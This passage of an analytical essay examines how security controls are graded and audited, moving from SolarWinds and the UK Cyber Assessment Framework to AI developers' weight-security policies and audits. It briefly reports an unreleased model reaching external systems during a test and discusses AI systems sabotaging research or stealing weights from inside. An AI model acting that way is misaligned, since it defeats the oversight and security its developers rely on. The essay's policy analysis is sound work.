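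The settlement is limited evidence because it resolved allegations without a court judgment. It also covered other failures, including the use of an outside email host without ensuring that it met the required security standard, so it is unclear how much of the $4.6 million was for the score. The score is also a total of mostly pass-fail findings, not a grade for one control. That probably made it easier to check, because each lost point can be traced to a requirement that someone can examine.

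A precise score still depends on its scope. In 2024, the Justice Department alleged that Georgia Tech had reported a score of 98 for a computing environment that did not correspond to any real system handling the defense information in question. The university's research corporation settled in 2025 for $875,000, and the allegations never went to trial. If they were true, the score was useless even if it was calculated correctly. An organization could therefore narrow or invent the scope of a numerical score, as it could with a pass-fail finding.

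SolarWinds' overall score of 3 could hardly have supported a similar case. The NIST framework has no formula for calculating the score and sets no minimum score, so an outsider could argue that a 3 was too generous but couldn't easily show that it was false.

### A middle grade with its own test

A scheme can also define the middle grade for each outcome before an assessment begins. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) does this in its Cyber Assessment Framework (CAF). Regulators use the framework to assess operators of essential services such as energy and water, and the government uses it to assess its own departments.

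The CAF has four objectives, which divide into 14 principles and then into "contributing outcomes". Version 3.2 has 39 of these outcomes, and version 4.0, from August 2025, has 41. An assessor grades each outcome as achieved, partially achieved or not achieved. Each grade has a column of statements called indicators of good practice. An outcome is normally graded not achieved if any statement in the "not achieved" column is true. It can be graded partially achieved or achieved only if every statement in that grade's column is true.

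The middle grade is therefore close to a pass-fail judgment against an easier test. In version 3.2, the authentication outcome roughly requires multifactor authentication on privileged access for the middle grade and on all user access for the top grade. The table applies these requirements to the company with 200 accounts, 20 of which belong to administrators, assuming every other statement for the grade is true.

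| Accounts with multifactor authentication | Strict reading of the indicators |
|---|---|
| 19 of 20 administrators | Not achieved |
| All 20 administrators, no one else | Partially achieved |
| All 20 administrators and 179 of 180 others | Partially achieved |
| All 200 | Achieved |

Unlike "Partially Implemented" in C2M2, this middle grade shows specifically that the administrators' accounts are protected. A company can't earn it by protecting the 100 easiest accounts. But the grade is the same whether the company has one account left to protect or 180, so the assessor's notes matter here too.

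The NCSC intends the indicators to inform an expert's judgment, not to serve as a checklist, and an organization may reach an outcome by other means. This is sensible because a list can't anticipate every system, but it leaves more room for dispute than strict use of the indicators would. An assessor who departs from the indicators should at least have to record why.

In version 3.2, some outcomes have no middle grade, including board direction, roles and responsibilities, and asset management. The reason is clear for roles and responsibilities, because people tend not to take responsibility for a duty that is only partly assigned. It is less obvious for asset management, since a list of 95% of an organization's systems is still useful. However, the organization can't assess or protect the systems it has left out.

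The third part of the scheme is the profile, a list of the grades an organization needs for each outcome. A profile can require "achieved" for one outcome and only "partially achieved" for another. A reader with both the profile and the grades can tell exactly where the organization falls short. Regulators can set a profile for their sector, whereas under C2M2 an organization chooses its own targets.

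The first premise of the charge hardly applies to such a scheme. "Partially achieved" fails if the profile requires "achieved" and passes otherwise, so an organization has to check the profile to know which. A reader who sees only the grade might still misunderstand it.

### What UK departments' results revealed

The UK government began assessing its departments under the CAF in April 2023, through a program called GovAssure. Each department identifies its critical systems and assigns them a "baseline" profile, or an "enhanced" one if they face greater threats. The department then grades itself, independent reviewers check the grades, and the department writes a plan for the improvements it needs.

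In January 2025, the National Audit Office, which audits the government for Parliament, reported the early results in *Government cyber resilience*. Independent reviewers had assessed 58 critical systems and found significant gaps. Several basic controls, including asset management, monitoring and incident planning, were at a low level across departments. The auditors concluded that the government would miss its aim of making its critical functions much harder to attack by 2025.

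Clear grades with a required level did not hide the shortfall, and they probably made it easier for the auditors to report. Part of the improvement must come from the independent reviewers, though, since departments had previously relied on self-assessment. The auditors' findings do not separate the effect of the grades from that of the reviewers.

The low result for asset management also needs some care, because this outcome is judged pass-fail even though the scheme is graded. The departments marked "not achieved" may include some that had listed nearly everything and others that had listed very little.

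Finding a gap did not ensure that anyone would close it. The audit office also reported that departments were using at least 228 old "legacy" systems in 2024 and had no fully funded plan to fix about half of them. Its account of the GovAssure results covered the government as a whole and did not list grades for named departments. That omission is understandable, because such a list would help attackers choose a target. But it leaves the public knowing that departments fell short without knowing which ones, so only people inside the government can hold a particular department to its profile.

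### What a grade needs before someone can answer for it

To hold someone responsible for an unfinished control, an outsider has to establish that the organization fell short, what it failed to do, who was supposed to do it, and when it was due. A grade alone does not establish any of these, so the record must also include information on each.

Readers need to know which grades count as performing the control, and the organization should not be able to change that cut-off after seeing its result. MORSECORP's scoring rule and the CAF profiles both existed before the assessments. It helps if someone else sets the cut-off, but a company that sets its own can still publish it before the assessment, so that any later change is visible.

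The record should name the systems, accounts or routes that still lack the control. SolarWinds' customer would have known from the label "partially mitigated" to ask a question, which a description of the critical issue would have answered. If the public version has to leave out details that would help a thief, someone outside the team that owns the control should see the full version.

The named owner of an unfinished control should be a person with the authority and money to finish it. The SolarWinds complaint cites a September 2020 form warning that engineers were receiving security issues faster than they could resolve them. Naming one of those engineers as the owner would have assigned blame without making a repair any more likely. In such a case, the owner should be whoever can hire more staff or delay a product.

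An unfinished control needs a completion date, because without one it can truthfully be called "in progress" for years. Missing that date also needs a consequence, such as a lower grade, a report to the board or the loss of a contract. A pass-fail scheme can lack a fixed deadline too, as CMMC does for temporary deficiencies, which it counts as MET.

For the invented developer that claimed to have reached SL3, a record with all four might look like this:

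| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Control | Two people approve every update to code that can access the weights |
| Grade | Partially Implemented |
| Cut-off | Every interface; this control does not yet count as performed |
| Gap | One engineer can change the evaluation tool without a second approval |
| Owner | Head of infrastructure |
| Date | March 31; after that, the developer switches the tool off until the second approval is in place |

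A reader of this record is unlikely to think the control is finished, despite its middle grade. If the tool is still running unchanged on April 1, the head of infrastructure will have missed a duty that anyone with the record can identify. The last three rows largely determine who has to do what, and replacing "Partially Implemented" with "Not met" would change almost nothing about that.

The four items take time to write and keep current, so a developer with hundreds of open gaps may reasonably start with the gaps that could expose the weights. The developer could also keep postponing the completion date. An assessor can guard against this by keeping the earlier dates on record, which show whether a control is late for the first time or has been two months from completion for two years.

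## How AI developers' weight security is reported and rated

AI developers mostly describe their weight security in safety policies, which set out the dangerous abilities they test their models for and the protections they apply if they find any. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with such a policy. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI make quite different kinds of judgment in their statements about weight security.

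| Statement | Kind of judgment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025: it has implemented its ASL-3 Security Standard | Pass-fail, against its own standard |
| Anthropic, July 2026: it will keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Comparison with its own past |
| Anthropic, July 2026: the most dangerous models will probably need security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" | Recommendation to the industry, with no claim about itself |
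| Google DeepMind, April 2026: some risks call for "Security Level 2+" | A target between two of RAND's levels |
| OpenAI, April 2025: it deploys certain models only once it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks | Pass-fail, with no public cut-off |
| OpenAI, May 2026: its practices align with Californian law and the EU's code of practice | Alignment with an outside document |

### What the companies promise

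The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities, High and Critical. OpenAI must sufficiently minimize the risks of a High model before deploying it, and those of a Critical model during development as well. According to the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, High capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement triggers security controls.

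OpenAI therefore has to give a yes or no at a definite moment. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decision. But outsiders can't tell from the word "sufficiently" whether the answer is right. A critic could say that the weights of a High model are still too easy to steal, and OpenAI could disagree, without either misreading the policy.

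The same commentary notes that OpenAI had not yet specified its response to Critical capabilities. This became a practical problem in 2026. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that the company was preparing another version of the framework and tightening network access and permissions on its research systems, after an unreleased model reached external systems during a test. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed a model at the Critical level for the first time and discussed the safeguards this required. When a company writes a requirement so close to the decision, the requirement may still be good, but the company already has a fair idea of what it can deliver.

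Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale more directly. In February 2025, it recommended a security level for each of its capability thresholds (Google DeepMind, 2025). It presented these levels as the minimum for the whole field and added that some aspects of its own security "may exceed" them, which means that other aspects could fall short.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* reached version 3.1 on April 17, 2026. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that the standard for misuse risks is now Security Level 2+, which is RAND's SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers.

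Those are largely the attackers that define RAND's SL3. The "+" amounts to SL3 if the extra measures would likely stop them, but if the measures would only make an attack harder, it describes an SL2 system with some of the SL3 work done. An assessor would need a list of the extra measures to tell which. Even with that list, the assessor wouldn't know what protects the weights today, because the level is a target. The commentary calls the new level an improvement but criticizes the framework for relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

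Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, separates its own promises from what it thinks the industry needs. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective July 8, lists both for each capability threshold. Two of the rows matter most for weight security:

- **AI that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons.** The recommendation to the industry is security of roughly SL4. Anthropic's own plan is to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use.
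- **AI that could replace the company's whole research staff at competitive cost, or that roughly doubles the pace of AI progress.** The recommendation is again roughly SL4, along with protection against malicious insiders up to the chief executive. Anthropic's own plan includes ambitious research into security, comprehensive logs of critical development work, and published reports.

Anthropic won't commit to the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. It says that if one developer paused to improve its protections while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace. An assessor could therefore find that Anthropic fully complies with its policy even if its security is well short of SL4.

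Unlike RAND's levels, the level Anthropic recommends also depends on which governments and companies have joined a credible industry-wide safety regime. Anthropic wants security to match the strongest plausible attackers outside the regime, and says that members need not treat each other as threats. Two developers with identical controls could therefore need different levels of security, depending on who had joined.

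### The ASL-3 standard and the insiders it left out

AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is Anthropic's name for a group of safeguards. Its deployment standard is meant to prevent misuse of the company's products, and its security standard is meant to prevent theft of the model weights. Anthropic announced in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025) that it had implemented both standards, and it released Claude Opus 4 under them. The company's previous model had not required them.

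On May 14, Anthropic changed which attackers its security standard covers. Until then, the only insiders the standard explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 of the policy excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. On its policy page, Anthropic calls this a "minor revision" that amended a footnote.

| Insider | ASL-3 before May 14, 2025 | ASL-3 afterwards | RAND's SL3 |
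|---|---|---|---|
| An employee with access but no unusual skill | Not excluded | Not excluded | Covered |
| A sophisticated employee acting alone | Not explicitly excluded | Excluded | Covered |
| A less sophisticated employee working for a state | Not explicitly excluded | Excluded | Probably beyond this level |
| A highly sophisticated employee working for a state | Excluded | Excluded | Beyond this level |

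The second row matters most here because RAND's SL3 is partly about stopping employees who turn against the company. A developer that meets ASL-3 does not necessarily meet SL3, or vice versa.

The footnote mattered a good deal because Anthropic had replaced detailed security requirements for ASL-3 with more general ones based on outcomes in October 2024. When a standard is defined by the attackers a system should stop, removing one makes the standard easier to meet, whereas a list of required controls would stay the same.

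Anthropic considers other threats more important than weight theft for both of the dangers that could trigger ASL-3. The first danger is that a model might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic argues that this risk comes from large numbers of users getting an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets around a model's safeguards, than through theft. It adds that few employees could steal the weights, so employees don't change the risk much. The second danger comes from AI systems that do AI research. Here the company is mostly concerned that a system might sabotage its work from inside, which generally doesn't require stolen weights.

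The argument about sabotage is fairly convincing, but the one about weapons is weaker. Anthropic's plans from 2024 included a rapid procedure for patching jailbreaks, but a developer can't patch a stolen copy of the weights. A thief could also publish that copy, so a single theft could give large numbers of users an unguarded model. Having few capable insiders makes a theft less likely but no less harmful.

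The case for excluding these insiders therefore depends on how many there are and how likely each is to steal. At the earlier illustrative rate of 0.1% per person per year, five such employees would create about a 0.5% chance of at least one theft a year, and 100 would create about a 9.5% chance. Anthropic's explanation of the change gives neither the number of insiders nor the likelihood that each would steal, so outsiders can't tell whether the remaining risk is negligible.

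The timing is also open to criticism, because Anthropic narrowed the standard in the same month that it claimed to meet it. This invites the suspicion that it could not have met the old version. The suspicion may be unfair, since Anthropic might have met both versions. Separate findings for each type of attacker could show whether it did, but a single finding of "implemented" can't.

In Anthropic's favor, it published the new version with a marked-up comparison, so anyone can see what it changed. A company can also guard against insiders its standard excludes, and Anthropic's earlier security plans included an insider threat program and simulated insider attacks. But someone who read only that the standard was in place could easily have assumed that it covered a skilled employee.

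### Seventeen planned safeguards

Anthropic has sometimes described individual controls. In October 2024, it published a list, which it called "non-binding", of 17 groups of security safeguards planned for ASL-3. The table shows how an assessor could test six of the measures on the list and what else they would need to know.

| Planned measure | Possible test | What the description leaves open |
|---|---|---|
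| Every endpoint, such as a laptop, runs only approved software | Try to run an unapproved program on a sample of laptops | How carefully the company approves software |
| Devices that fall behind on critical updates lose some access | Leave a laptop without an update | How many days count as behind |
| Several people authorize changes to production code, and nobody keeps permanent high-level access to the weights | Ask an engineer to change the code alone | Whether some tools fall outside "production code" |
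| Access to the weights is temporary and requires a hardware device, a justification and an employee's approval | Request access without a justification | How many people get access, and for how long |
| Decoys, including fake weights, reveal intruders | Open a decoy and wait for an alert | How many decoys there are, and where |
| Staff regularly sweep the premises for intruders | Stage an entry before a sweep | How often "regularly" is |

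The first measure is unusually easy to judge because "every" makes the required coverage clear. The second would be as clear if it had a deadline like RAND's. The third could have the same gap as the invented developer's approval rule if the company doesn't count its evaluation tools as production code.

Anthropic said that "many" of the measures were already in place. This is a rough grade for the whole list, since "many" could mean 9 of the 17 groups or 15, and readers can't tell which ones were unfinished. The company said it was balancing transparency against the need to protect sensitive details, which is reasonable because a list of missing controls would help a thief.

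On the same page, Anthropic described some of its other shortcomings much more precisely. For example, it admitted that it had finished one round of model evaluations three days late and that some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. An outsider can compare these admissions with the policy and judge how serious they are. Because they concern model testing, they are safer to publish than a description of an unprotected server. A developer could describe its security just as precisely to an outside reviewer who has agreed to keep the details private.

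By 2026, Anthropic had moved further away from prescribing particular controls. It still uses ASL labels for its present safeguards, but it considers a specific list of controls "overly rigid" for future models. It prefers to state what a developer should be able to argue and which attackers the argument should cover. This lets a company adopt a better control without first rewriting its policy, but it gives assessors less to check, and Anthropic accepts that developers may have very different views of what counts as good risk mitigation.

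### Risk Reports and roadmaps

The 2026 policy requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must describe the safeguards in place on a particular date, including those for security, and discuss how effective they are. It must also explain any noteworthy departures from the practices in the previous report. Such a report comes closer to an assessment than a list of plans does, but Anthropic's own experts write it, and the company's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate.

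The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also discusses weight security in connection with AI systems that might act against the company's wishes. The discussion is a subsection of less than a page in an appendix on monitoring the company's internal use of AI. It appears among measures that block actions, next to the isolation of models during training. A model with access to company systems could presumably steal weights too, and RAND's categories of human attackers don't describe that case very well.

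The company has to mark what it removes from the public version and briefly justify the removals where it can. At least 200 employees receive the full text, so people who know the systems have a chance to notice an exaggerated claim, though they are judging their employer's work.

Anthropic also keeps a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it describes as "public goals against which we will openly grade our progress". Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* includes a goal, set in February 2026, of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. The deadline was January 1, 2027, and the company marked the goal "Completed" on October 6, 2026.

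That goal had a cut-off and a date set in advance, so "Completed" is a fairly informative pass-fail finding, even though the company was judging itself. But the word can also mean much less. By April 2026, Anthropic had counted another goal as achieved because it had launched its "moonshot" research projects, which include work on security against the best-resourced attackers. It then replaced that goal with more detailed ones for the projects. Launching the research was progress, but it did not in itself make the weights safer.

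Two kinds of outside review could test these claims. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to check whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. The review focuses on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the company could pass every year and still have poor security. For example, a reviewer could confirm that the company published its reports on time and shared them with enough employees without testing any of the controls on the weights.

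The other kind of review covers the Risk Report itself. One or more outside experts read the parts that the public can't see and comment on whether the report contains enough information and how strong its reasoning is. They also note any disagreements and suggest how Anthropic could reduce risk further. Reviewing organizations must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and Anthropic must let them publish their criticisms if they leave out confidential details. The policy doesn't ask them for an overall verdict or a grade. This suits a field without agreed standards, but a customer who wanted to know whether the weights were safe enough would have to judge from the comments.

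Anthropic has to hold such a review only if a report covers a model past the threshold for automated research and the company has removed so much from the report that outsiders could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. The trust that helps oversee the company can also ask for a review at any time.

The first condition may now apply. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, a Romanian news article citing Gizmodo, describes the documents Anthropic filed with the SEC before its stock market listing. On November 2, 2026, the company warned that it might be approaching the threshold. In the November 10 version, it indicated that the threshold should be treated as already reached. According to Playtech, this change reflects a new assessment of what coming models could do, not necessarily a recent technical discovery.

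If that account is right, Anthropic has reached the point at which it recommends roughly SL4 for the whole industry, though its policy does not require it to reach SL4 itself. It promises to delay development until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk, but only if it has a clear lead over its competitors. If all of them have strong protections, it promises to match them, as far as it can judge. The second promise is hard to act on while developers disclose so little about their security, because Anthropic may not know what it has to match.

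### When outsiders score documents

Outsiders who rate developers face the same shortage of information, so they often judge policies and public conduct. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi relays complaints from Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic. Calvin objects, among other things, that in its 2026 policy the company gave up unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it can't provide enough assurance about risk, and that a separate compliance framework contains nothing binding on models the company uses internally.

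Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered with a list of costly decisions, such as delaying a model and supporting a California safety law. Both lists may help a reader decide how far to trust the company, but an assessor could not use either to judge how well Anthropic protects its weights.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang and colleagues (2025) scored companies against a rubric using their public disclosures, and found low scores for the commitment to protect model weights. Because the scores depend on what companies disclosed, a low score is much weaker evidence about a company's security than about its disclosure.

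Suppose one developer has implemented every SL3 measure but publishes nothing, while another has implemented half of them and publishes its full plan. A rater who relies on public documents would have to give the first a zero and could give the second a good score, even though the second developer's weights would be easier to steal. Because a zero can reflect either missing security measures or missing disclosure, it is as ambiguous as the lowest grade in SolarWinds' 2017 assessment.

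Such ratings can still be useful. People can reasonably ask how a company kept a public promise, and a low score gives the company a reason to answer. The rater could avoid most of the confusion by writing "not disclosed" when a developer hasn't published the information, and giving a zero only when the evidence shows that a control is missing. But if the rater then left undisclosed items out of an average, a developer could raise its score by publishing only its successes, so readers would also need to know how many items the average covered.

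### What an audit can establish

Auditors can see evidence that companies don't publish, so they could settle some of these questions, though their findings would depend partly on the standard they apply. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to a "state-of-the-art" safety and security framework. METR points out that the code defines this as work at the forefront of the field that goes "beyond best practice". A developer could therefore meet the commitment one year and miss it the next because the rest of the field had improved. Assessors have to judge where the field stands as well as what the developer has done.

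METR has also drafted a more specific framework of its own. It calls for security that meets at least RAND's SL3 goals, and for independent verification when a decision has high stakes. An auditor could then test for an outcome, starting from the SL3 benchmark, but SL3 would still be difficult to judge.

OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework on May 28 to explain how its practices "align" with the EU code and with California's transparency law for frontier AI. A claim of alignment is harder to disprove than a claim to have met each requirement. SolarWinds likewise argued that a company could follow the NIST framework and still give itself low scores. An auditor could make OpenAI's claim more useful by recording the evidence for each requirement.

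More audits seem likely. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. On September 29, 2026, six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary White House accord. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*.

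When an audit is required, someone also has to decide whether the auditor reports a pass-fail verdict, a grade or a description of the gaps. The auditor could reasonably give the full list of gaps to the company's board and a regulator, and give the public a verdict along with the standard and its exclusions.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes reporting assurance levels, which grade how much confidence a reader can place in an auditor's finding, whereas the other grades discussed so far mostly describe the control. For example, suppose three auditors at the company with 200 accounts each test some accounts at random for multifactor authentication, find no gap and record the requirement as met.

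| Accounts tested | Chance of finding a gap if 1 account is open | Chance if 10 accounts are open |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 41% |
| 50 | 25% | 95% |
| 200 | 100% | 100% |

All three findings are the same, but they don't deserve the same confidence. The auditor who tested 50 accounts can more or less rule out that ten are open, but not that one is. If each test gives the right answer, only the auditor who tested all 200 can rule out both. A grade for the control would not show this difference, because all three auditors would grade it "Fully Implemented".

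Sampling can leave doubt about an audit's findings, and so can relying on the company's own list of accounts or on staff who know what the auditor hopes to see. A higher assurance level should therefore require better access as well as larger samples. This costs money and exposes more people to sensitive details, so it makes sense to spend the most effort on controls whose failure could expose the weights.

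A reviewer can also doubt a report's method but accept its conclusion. According to Zvi's summary, METR questioned the method of a Risk Report but affirmed that the risk was low. A single grade would have either hidden METR's doubts about the method or made the risk look higher than METR thought it was.

Greater confidence that a developer meets a standard also doesn't make the standard cover more threats. In May 2025, an auditor with complete access might have become almost certain that Anthropic met its amended security standard. The auditor could not have concluded from this that the model weights were protected against a sophisticated employee acting alone, because the standard no longer covered that threat.
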